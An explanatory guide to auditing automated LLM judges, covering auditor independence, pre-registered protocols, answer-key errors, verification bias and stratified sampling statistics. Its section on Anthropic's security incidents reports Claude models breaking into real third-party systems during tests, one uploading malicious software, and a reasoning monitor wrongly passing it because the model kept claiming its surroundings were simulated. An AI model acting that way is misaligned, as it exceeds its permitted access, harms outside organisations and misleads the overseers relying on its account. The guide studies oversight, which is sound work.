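Technical independence protects against the auditor sharing the standard that the team used to tune the automated judge. Managerial and financial independence protect the audit from the team's interest in the result.

### Held-out sets, internal auditors and outside bodies

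A company can check a judge in three main ways: let the tuning team use a held-out set, ask a separate internal team, or bring in an outside body. The table shows who usually controls each part of the work.

| | Held-out set | Separate internal team | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Tuning team | Internal auditors | Outside auditors, if they can see the full records |
| Criteria | Tuning team | Internal auditors, often within company policy | Outside auditors, or both sides by prior agreement |
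| Labels | Tuning team or its experts | Staff who had no part in the judge | People whom the outside body recruits |
| Analysis | Tuning team | Internal auditors | Outside auditors |
| Publication | Tuning team or its managers | Company management | Outside body, within the limits of its contract |

A held-out set corrects for a judge's chance fit to the tuning labels, provided that the set is large enough and the team uses it only once. The 15 to 20 outputs that Chrome for Developers recommends are too few to estimate the false-pass rate reliably. If 4 of 20 outputs are wrong, a judge that passes 45% of wrong answers will reject all four about 9% of the time. If the team dislikes the result, revises the prompt and tests again on the same outputs, the held-out set becomes another tuning set.

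A held-out set can also fail to reveal a bias in the comparison a team wants to make. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models reproduce facts less faithfully when the facts are false. On a scale from 1 to 5, the loss of faithfulness was 0.177 when DeepSeek scored the texts and 0.049 when Kimi K3 scored the same texts. Kochelka and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's overall agreement with their labels on the tuning texts would not have revealed the problem.

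Kimi K3, the judge the researchers preferred, was also biased. It scored texts based on true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts based on altered facts only 0.16 points higher. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times the loss measured with Kimi K3. Its kappa was almost the same on old and new texts, so a stable kappa did not rule out this bias. The researchers found it by comparing the judge with people separately for each type of text. A team can make such comparisons for its own judge, but only for the differences it thinks to check.

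A separate internal team can bring different readers and criteria at moderate cost. Its labels count as audit labels if nobody on the team took part in the evaluation loop. Its greatest weakness is publication, because the same managers may supervise both teams and decide who sees the result. This hardly matters for a judge that ranks drafts of a product feature, but it matters a good deal when a company cites the judge's scores to customers or regulators.

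An outside body can control everything in the table, but often doesn't. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI systems, has worked with Anthropic under several arrangements. These concerned the risks of Anthropic's models, not its judges, but they show that "independent" can describe a wide range of relationships.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they based the review solely on Anthropic's own report, so they had no control over which evidence they saw.

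Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), says that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

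METR soon used its right to talk about redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also disagreed with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

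Another arrangement gave Anthropic more influence over the wording. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation for the Claude Mythos 5.2 model documentation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free access is a weaker tie than a fee, but a company can still stop an evaluation by withdrawing it.

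### Anthropic's review of its security incidents

In 2026, an automated search in Anthropic's investigation of its own models missed something serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests.

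The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR to investigate. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems.

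Anthropic's own staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because they had to compile records for someone else. They might have found it eventually anyway, so the case is only suggestive. Still, it shows that preparing for an outside audit can uncover gaps before the auditors have read anything. No check of the judge's verdicts could have exposed this gap, since the automated search had never considered those transcripts.

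The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring up to a point, but it depends on whether the first scan flagged the right transcripts and Claude judged them correctly. People would have to read samples of both the flagged and unflagged transcripts to check.

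Automated review calls for caution because a monitor can accept a model's wrong account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested whether a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and wrongly passed the incident.

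People at Anthropic had also been too trusting. In July, the company said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after researchers reran parts of the transcripts with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. This correction came from inside the company, so self-review can work when people have the time and are willing to reopen a conclusion.

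Internal review can also fail when the automated system is right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that automated monitors flagged flaws in some of the tasks used to train models. Human reviewers at the company dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers dismissed them, but new tasks were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, which may have put the reviewers under pressure to clear the queue.

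METR's agreement to investigate the incidents initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so its conclusions cannot yet be compared with Anthropic's.

### Context, cost and the place of self-checks

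The most practical objection to outside auditors is that they don't know the product. Someone who had never used Honeycomb's query language could hardly have graded the queries Carter graded. An auditor who lacks context may reject valid answers, which inflates the false-pass share, or accept errors a specialist would notice.

But auditors can learn from the team without letting it decide the labels. The team can supply product documentation and answer factual questions, preferably in writing. It can also contest a label afterwards with evidence, as long as the auditors make the final decision and record any change. A company might recruit an engineer who uses the same kind of tool at another firm and so has the necessary knowledge but no attachment to the prompt. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic rests on similar reasoning, since it gives outsiders an insider's information without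 making them answerable to the company's managers.

Expense is also a fair objection, though an audit of a judge needn't be very large. At ten minutes per answer, one person can grade 200 answers in about 33 hours, and having a second person grade them all brings the total to about 67 hours. Medical or legal answers take longer and need more expensive graders. Finding outsiders, agreeing on confidentiality and giving them access may cost more than the grading. It makes sense to pay for outsiders where a false pass would do serious harm or where people outside the company rely on the score, and to use a separate internal team for the rest.

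The tuning team's own checks are still necessary. In the study of true and altered facts, 108 held-out labels were enough to show that DeepSeek was a poor judge, and paying outsiders to find a fault like that would be wasteful. Even so, outsiders helped prompt the change of judge, since Kochelka and colleagues thank their paper's anonymous reviewers for motivating them to use a better one. Audit labels are also hard to replace, and once a team has used them to repair its judge, the next audit needs a fresh sample. A team should therefore hand over a judge for audit only when it can find nothing more to fix.

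### Whether the law requires an audit

There seems to be no general legal duty to have people audit an automated judge. The closest new law in the United States is Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028. These audits cover companies, and would presumably reach a judge only if a developer's safety claims depended on the judge's grades. Even then, an auditor might confirm that the company had followed its procedures without rereading any answers.

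Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge, too, concerns companies and their models more than the tools that grade those models.

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that score job applicants, is a closer parallel. Employers who use such a tool must have it audited every year by an independent auditor, and the city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The required audit compares results between groups of applicants, by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not test whether the scores are correct, so a tool that gave equally high marks to unqualified applicants from every group could pass.

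## What to fix before anyone reads an answer

Even auditors with no stake in a judge can get very different error rates from the same answers, depending on what they count as wrong. Before reading any answers, they should therefore write a protocol that sets out the claim under test, the exact judge, the answers it graded, the definition of a wrong answer and the result that would count as failure.

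### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues tried an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia was built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and included a verifier, an automated judge that checked its proofs. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

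Human mathematicians then graded the 212 answers. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant, and the other 50 were valid proofs of a different, often trivial, statement.

Eight of the 13 were not new, because a solution already existed in the literature. Of the remaining five, three solved only part of a problem.

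| What the answer must do | Answers that do it | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|
| Give a technically correct solution | 63 of 200 | 68.5% |
| Also address the question Erdős meant | 13 of 200 | 93.5% |
| Also be new, as far as anyone knows | 5 of 200 | 97.5% |
| Also solve the whole problem | 2 of 200 | 99% |

A developer who wants to know whether the verifier can follow a proof needs the first row, while a company announcing that its AI has solved open problems needs the third or fourth. An auditor who chooses a row after seeing the grades can make the verifier look either mediocre or almost useless.

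The protocol should also cover the 12 ambiguous answers, although they matter less. Under the first standard, the false-pass share among all 212 answers is 65% if the ambiguous ones count as right and 70% if they count as wrong.

The count of 13 is better supported than the count of 137. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and Feng and colleagues accepted noisier judgments to narrow the pool quickly. Specialists then examined the 27 most promising answers. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as people found earlier work, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) now gives the number as four. Feng and colleagues give no miss rate because they report no human grades for the 488 answers that the verifier did not pass.

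AI systems have since solved much harder Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports about 60 AI contributions by July with no significant human involvement and no known comparable work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 difficult and interesting conjectures that were still open in August. GPT-6 Astra resolved two on a budget of $300 per conjecture, and five when the researchers added more attempts, many with larger budgets.

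GPT-6 Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This prevents flawed proofs from passing, but a correct proof can still prove the wrong statement if the problem was mistranslated into Lean. Bloom therefore checked each of the 18 conjectures that software had translated for the benchmark against the original problem.

### The claim, the judge and the log

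"The judge is reliable" is too vague for an audit to refute. A protocol for a company whose chatbot answers tax questions might instead look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5% of the answers the judge passes are wrong |
| Judge | The model version, settings, prompt and pass mark in use on 1 October |
| Log | All 10,000 answers from version 3 of the chatbot that the judge passed in October |
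| Unit | The whole answer to one customer |
| Wrong | A customer who relied on the answer would file an incorrect return under the rules in force that day |
| Severe | The mistake would cost the customer over $1,000 |
| Unclear cases | Report them separately, but count them as wrong in the decision |
| Decision | Read 200 randomly chosen answers, and accept the judge if at most 4 are wrong and none is severely wrong |

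*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer checklist of 45 questions for teams that use language-model judges. The questions cover the model's version, settings and date of access, how the team chose its criteria, and what those criteria miss.

The record should also include any code that processes answers or verdicts. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found a test program for tax questions that deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejected a correct answer. Fixing the program raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

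Recording a model's name may not be enough, because a provider can change the model behind it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The average score shifted in all five pairs by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One provider also withdrew a model during the study. To detect changes in a model, Sunkavalli had each judge regrade the same 12 essays at three different times, and saved every request and reply in a log that nobody could overwrite. Auditors checking verdicts that have already been logged should use those verdicts and not run the judge again.

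A judge's error rate can change when the system it grades changes, even if the judge itself stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used fixed judges to grade code from 35 versions of a programming agent. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed code when it came from more capable agents. Correcting the scores of new versions with error rates measured on older ones increased the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

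A log should cover one version of the answering system, or record which version produced each answer. Once the log is closed, nobody may add, remove or regenerate answers.

### The unit graded

If each answer contains 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of answers will contain an error. Both figures are accurate, but a customer who relies on whole answers needs the error rate per answer.

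The choice matters in mathematics as well. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system that resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems, but had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

An audit of AI agents should usually treat the whole task as the unit. One test that Xiao and Cai examined asks an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget is sufficient. The test program gave full marks to replies with the right totals, even when they drew the wrong conclusion about the budget.

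### Criteria drawn from the purpose of the task

An auditor decides what counts as wrong by considering the request, the people who will use the answer, and the rules or facts the answer must conform to. An auditor who copied the judge prompt instead would miss any criteria that the prompt leaves out.

*RubricBench* (2026) gives an example of a question that lacked information needed for a calculation. Under criteria written by a model, an answer that pointed out the gap failed, and one that invented the missing assumptions passed. Under criteria written by humans, the results were reversed. An auditor working from the model's criteria would have confirmed the false pass.

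Making a judge's prompt clearer may not make the judge better at measuring what it is meant to measure. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change.

A drawback of separate criteria is that a disagreement no longer shows what went wrong. The judge may have misapplied its prompt, or it may have faithfully applied a prompt that omits something important. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a judge was inconsistent when grading four code changes with the same effect, giving three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. To separate the two kinds of failure, auditors can finish labelling by their own criteria, then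 read the judge prompt and record whether each false pass also violates it.

This comparison can reveal an easy fix. Most of the Erdős problems that Aletheia misread involved ambiguous terms or notation, and nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's website. Auditors who graded only by what Aletheia was told would have accepted many of the 50 irrelevant proofs and missed a fault that a page of definitions might largely correct.

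Developers can reasonably object that a task's purpose is open to interpretation and that auditors may impose their own preferences. Auditors might demand a particular tool when several would do, or assume a context the user never mentioned. Each criterion should therefore cite the request, a rule or a documented need. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of medical research agents, physicians mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", and settle disagreements in writing before the criteria are frozen. The researchers also tried the criteria on empty answers. The judge treated the empty answer as a refusal in 14 of 30 cases, so they reworded the criterion responsible.

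Some answers will still be debatable, and the protocol should specify how to count them. For *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), one of the researchers checked 15 of a judge's verdicts on legal questions and found two probably wrong and four debatable. The error rate was 13%, or 40% if the debatable verdicts are counted as errors.

### Grades of severity

An answer can be dangerous without containing a false statement. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a clinician reviewed a model's answers to 56 questions about the heart. The clinician flagged only one incorrect fact, but judged that eight answers could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical input. The model often failed to ask for missing clinical details.

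Auditors of medical answers should define "wrong" by the harm an answer would cause a patient, and grade how severe that harm would be. Some benchmarks combine severity and quality in one score. *EvidenceAgentBench*, for example, deducts six points for a fabricated citation but awards only five for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. Counting the errors in each grade separately is clearer for an audit, because an average can hide a few severe ones.

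The protocol also needs a written rule for hedging, so that auditors can count confident wrong answers separately.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many judges compare answers with a reference answer, or key. If the key is wrong, the judge can reject correct answers and pass incorrect ones. In one tax benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, the instructions were to replace a negative amount with zero, but the program that produced the key skipped this step. In one case, the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. The judge rejected the correct answer and would have accepted one that repeated the mistake. Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

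A test program can also pass wrong answers by checking too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one, forming their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks.

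As in SWE-bench Verified, many of the faults cause correct code to fail. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers said the main problem was tests that check too little, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The true figure could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

Having experts check the answer key beforehand helps, but they can miss errors. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems to create the older SWE-bench Verified, yet its later audit found serious flaws in many of the problems it had kept.

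Auditors need a way to record these cases. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists attributed each of 308 apparent errors to the model, the grader or the benchmark. They attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. But for four of the six benchmarks, they examined only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they would not have noticed a wrong answer that passed because it matched a wrong answer key.

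One label per case isn't enough for auditing passed answers, because the answer and the key can both be wrong. The auditor should record separately whether the answer is right, whether the key is right and whether the judge applied the key correctly. In the tax example, a $387 refund is a false pass because the customer would receive a wrong answer. But the judge applied the key correctly, so the key needs fixing.

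For each faulty answer key, the auditor should record the version, the evidence and the effect on the grade, and keep the original beside the correction. Xiao and Cai replace a key only when the task materials determine the right answer. Otherwise, they leave the case unresolved or exclude it. The auditor can regrade existing answers with a corrected key, but needs to collect new answers if the question itself was corrected.

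Sometimes even the original source of a question is wrong. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as it appeared in Bloom's database, which had accurately copied it from a 1995 paper by Erdős. The problem asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. Outside experts told Feng and colleagues that Erdős had misstated his own question, leaving out a limit on the graph's size.

### Turning a tolerance into a decision

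The tolerable false-pass share depends on how much harm people will accept, which statistics can't settle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares it to a speed limit, where a society accepts some accidents in exchange for faster travel. If the tax company passes 10,000 answers a month and could find and correct at most 500 mistaken returns, its tolerance can't exceed 5%.

Finding errors in 5% of a sample would not show that the judge meets this limit, because the sample may have been lucky. The auditor should instead accept the judge only if the upper end of the margin of error is no higher than 5%. For a random sample of 200 and a one-sided 95% confidence level, this gives the following rule:

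- With 4 or fewer wrong answers, the judge meets the limit.
- With 5 to 15, the result is inconclusive.
- With 16 or more, the false-pass share is probably above 5%.

The company must decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. The tax protocol treats it as a failure, which protects customers but can reject a good judge. A judge whose true false-pass share is 5% has less than a 3% chance of being accepted. At a true share of 2%, the chance is only 63%, though a larger sample would raise that.

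*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a similar rule for automated diagnoses, requiring the lower end of the margin of error for accuracy to reach 95%. A result of one mistake in 60 cases fails this rule, even though the observed accuracy is 98.3%.

Severe errors need their own limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that the person responsible for the process set a separate tolerance for each type of critical error. Finding no severe errors in 200 answers shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no severe errors.

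These rules protect against wishful thinking only if the auditor sets them before the labels arrive. Suppose the auditor finds 6 wrong answers among the 200. The company could point out that 3% is below 5%, argue that two of them are debatable, or ask the auditor to read another 50. Each response might sound reasonable, but the company would probably not have made it if the first result had been favourable.

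Adamczewski and Bloom kept to their $300 limit even when it was inconvenient. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931, but the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so they left the result out of the benchmark score and reported it separately.

A decision rule fixed in advance can still have gaps. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) set its rule in advance, then found two ways to use the judge's verdicts that led to different conclusions. Trying the protocol on a few answers from outside the log can expose such problems early. If the auditor has to change the protocol later, the record should show the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen the labels.

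Auditors can also prove that they did not secretly change the plan. Before Han and Kim extracted the human labels for their final test, they recorded a hash of the settings and sample, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Li stored a plan in a private repository, but acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than an independent timestamp. Auditors can get such a timestamp with almost no effort by sending the hash to someone outside both the audit and the company.

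## Drawing a random sample of passed answers

Once the protocol is written and the log is closed, the auditor chooses which answers people will read. Suppose the log contains 20,000 answers, of which the judge passed 16,000. Of the passed answers, 12,000 were stated without hedging and received the judge's top score. The other 4,000 received a lower score or were hedged.

To estimate the false-pass share, the auditor must choose passed answers at random, with known probabilities. If a program draws 200 of the 12,000 top-rated answers at random, each has a 1-in-60 chance of selection, so each answer that people read represents 60 in the log. An auditor who instead picks 200 that look interesting can't know how many answers each one represents.

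The draw takes a few lines of code. The auditor numbers the passed answers and picks the sample with a random number generator, which starts from a value called a seed. The same seed produces the same sample, so anyone who knows it can repeat the draw. It is best to choose the seed after the log has closed, for example by rolling dice in front of both sides. A team that knew the seed earlier could work out which answers people would read, and an auditor working alone could try several seeds and keep the most convenient sample.

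### Verification bias

Many teams instead have people review only the answers that look doubtful, such as those that score low or on which two judges disagree. Reviewers find errors this way, but they don't count the wrong answers that the judge confidently passed.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. The definitive check for prostate cancer is a biopsy, but doctors usually recommend one only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a certain threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. A pass from an automated judge is like a low PSA result, because it usually means nobody checks any further.

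Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that predictive values are still unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked. One of these values is the share of people with a negative result who are in fact healthy, which corresponds to the share of passed answers that are right. An auditor can therefore ignore the failed answers and still get an unbiased false-pass share, as long as the passes to read are chosen at random. If confidence or complaints also influence the choice, the estimate will be biased unless the auditor corrects for them.

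In the log of 20,000 answers, suppose a team reads a random 200 of the 4,000 less confident passes and finds 40 wrong. It can estimate that 800 of the 4,000 are wrong, but it knows nothing about the other 12,000 passes. On that estimate, the false-pass share could be anywhere from 5% (800 of 16,000), if all the others are right, to 80% (12,800 of 16,000), if they are all wrong. Choi and colleagues give a general formula for these limits on what a team can conclude from its labels without sampling the rest.

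Reading disputed answers has the same drawback. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, other models repeated almost all of one judge's most confident errors, so a search for disagreements would have missed them.

Selective checking distorts the miss rate even more. A judge with a true miss rate of 45% might pass 8,500 of 10,000 answers, with 900 wrong answers among the passes and 1,100 among the 1,500 fails. A team that concentrates on failures finds 110 wrong answers in the 150 failed ones it reads, and 9 in the 85 passed ones. The judge passed only 9 of the 119 wrong answers the team found, so the team would estimate a miss rate of 8%.

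Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. It scales up the findings from each group to the size of that group:

- Wrong answers among the passes: 9/85 × 8,500 = 900
- Wrong answers among the fails: 110/150 × 1,500 = 1,100
- Miss rate: 900 / (900 + 1,100) = 45%

The correction works only if the answers within each group were chosen at random, or if the auditor knows what else influenced the choice. It is also imprecise when people find few errors among the passes. Each of the 9 errors represents 100 answers in the log, so if the sample had happened to include 6 or 12 instead, the estimate would have been 35% or 52%. The simulation study that uses the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when there are few missed cases.

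A related bias arises when people check some answers less thoroughly than others. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who failed the test were to have an X-ray and those who passed got a follow-up phone call. Some of those who passed had an X-ray anyway. When they used these patients to correct the results, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test was meant to reach. In an audit of a judge, confident answers should be checked as thoroughly as doubtful ones.

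### How much a clean sample proves

An auditor who finds no errors in a random sample can't conclude that there are none in the log. If a fraction p of the passes is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen passes are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out p with 95% confidence when that chance is no more than 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a false-pass share of 5% takes 59 clean answers, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The upper limit on the share is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean answers. The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 299 clean answers are enough to rule out 1% in a log of 16,000 passes or 16 million.

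The smallest sample that could rule out a given share is often too small in practice, because a single error spoils it. If 1% of passes are wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 55% chance of being clean. A larger sample leaves room for a few errors:

| Wrong answers found | Sample needed to rule out 5% | Sample needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

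The auditor has to choose a row in advance. Otherwise, someone who finds one error in 59 answers might read another 34 and use the next row. If the false-pass share is exactly 5%, allowing this second try raises the chance of wrongly ruling it out from about 5% to 7.5%.

A perfect record on a small sample can be weaker evidence than it looks. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes mathematical proofs and uses separate AI agents to verify them. When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Mathematicians in the relevant fields reviewed and confirmed all 17. By contrast, most of the proofs passed by the verifier in Aletheia were flawed.

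If the 17 proofs were a random sample of everything the QED verifier would accept, the 95% upper limit on its false-pass share would be 1 − 0.05^(1/17), or about 16%. Even if 16% of the proofs it accepted were wrong, a random sample of 17 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no wrong ones.

The 17 were not a random sample, and they probably weren't independent cases either. An and colleagues list 13 proof runs in the mode they use for harder problems, and ten of these belong to one project on fluid equations. If a verifier tends to be right or wrong about a whole project, the number of projects matters more than the number of proofs. Five projects with no errors would only lower the upper limit on the error rate to 45%.

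### Weighting the results

The auditor can learn about confident errors by dividing the passes into strata, groups to sample separately. In the log of 20,000 answers, one stratum is the 12,000 top-rated answers and the other is the remaining 4,000 passes. People read 200 answers from each and find 10 wrong in the top-rated sample and 40 wrong in the other.

The raw share is 50 wrong answers out of 400, or 12.5%. This is too high for the log as a whole, because the less confident answers make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the passes. The auditor has to weight each stratum by its size. If W is a stratum's share of all passes and p is the share of its sampled answers that are wrong, then

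false-pass share = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Here, W₁ is 12,000/16,000, or 0.75, and W₂ is 0.25. The shares of wrong answers are 10/200, or 0.05, and 40/200, or 0.20. The result is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0875, or 8.75%.

Counting answers gives the same figure. Each top-rated answer in the sample represents 60 in the log, and each of the others represents 20. The 10 errors among the top-rated answers therefore represent 600 false passes, and the 40 among the others represent 800, for a total of 1,400 out of 16,000.

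The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another:

standard error = √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

1. For the top-rated stratum, 0.75² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 200 = 0.000134.
2. For the other stratum, 0.25² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 200 = 0.000050.
3. The sum is 0.000184, and its square root is 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 2.7 points, so it runs from about 6.1% to 11.4%.

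The log therefore probably contains between 1,000 and 1,800 false passes. The auditor compares the one-sided 95% upper limit, 11.0%, with any maximum in the protocol. The full formula also corrects for sampling without replacement, but this makes almost no difference here because people read only a small part of each stratum.

The standard error formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If people had found no errors among the 200 top-rated answers, the formula would give that stratum a standard error of zero, as if its error rate were known to be zero. But up to 1.5% of the stratum's answers could still be wrong, which would mean almost 180 false passes. When people find few or no errors in a stratum, the auditor should use an interval designed for small counts.

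The auditor should also report the strata separately. The false-pass share for top-rated answers is 5%, with an interval of about 2.7% to 9.0% by the Wilson method, which works better for small counts. The 600 false passes among top-rated answers are about 43% of the total, even though each top-rated answer is much less likely to be wrong. A team that checked only the less confident answers would have missed them all.

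The auditor must assign every passed answer to a stratum before drawing the sample. The judge's scores are already in the log, and a simple program can detect hedging by looking for words such as "probably" or "may". The program will misclassify some answers, but this doesn't bias the overall estimate. If a reader notices that an answer in the top-rated stratum hedges, the answer still counts as part of that stratum when the results are weighted. Similarly, Choi and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence can be useful for forming strata even if it is inaccurate, because the random sampling and the weights make the estimate valid.

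### Dividing the reading between strata

An auditor with time for 400 answers can read the same number from each stratum (equal allocation) or sample each stratum in proportion to its size (proportional allocation). Under variance-based (Neyman) allocation, the auditor reads more from strata that are large or have a false-pass share close to 50%, where the labels vary most. Each stratum's sample is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the stratum's share of all passed answers and p is its false-pass share.

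The table assumes that the true false-pass shares are 5% and 20%. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Top-rated answers read | Other passes read | Standard error, all passes | Standard error, top-rated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| Proportional | 300 | 100 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Variance-based | 248 | 152 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Mostly top-rated | 350 | 50 | 1.66 | 1.16 |

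A simple random sample of 400 from all the passes would have a standard error of 1.41, so none of the first three methods improves on it much. The choice matters more when the strata are very unequal. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, equal allocation nearly doubled the error compared with proportional allocation, because most of the answers were in one stratum. Proportional allocation is a safe default because it requires no guess about error rates.

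Variance-based allocation needs each stratum's false-pass share, which nobody knows beforehand. Auditors can estimate it by reading a small pilot sample first. Choi and colleagues read 10 answers from each stratum and add half an answer to the count of each outcome, so that a pilot with no false passes doesn't make the stratum look free of them. They then use the results to divide the remaining reading among the strata.

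This makes the calculation slightly more complicated. The pilot results influence how many further answers people read, so pooling all the labels can bias the estimate. If a stratum contains N answers and the pilot covered m of them, then

stratum share = (wrong answers in the pilot + (N − m) × share wrong in the later sample) / N

Variance-based allocation has a drawback for finding confident errors. It assigns few answers to a stratum that seems nearly error-free, but the audit is often meant to check whether the top-rated answers really are nearly error-free.

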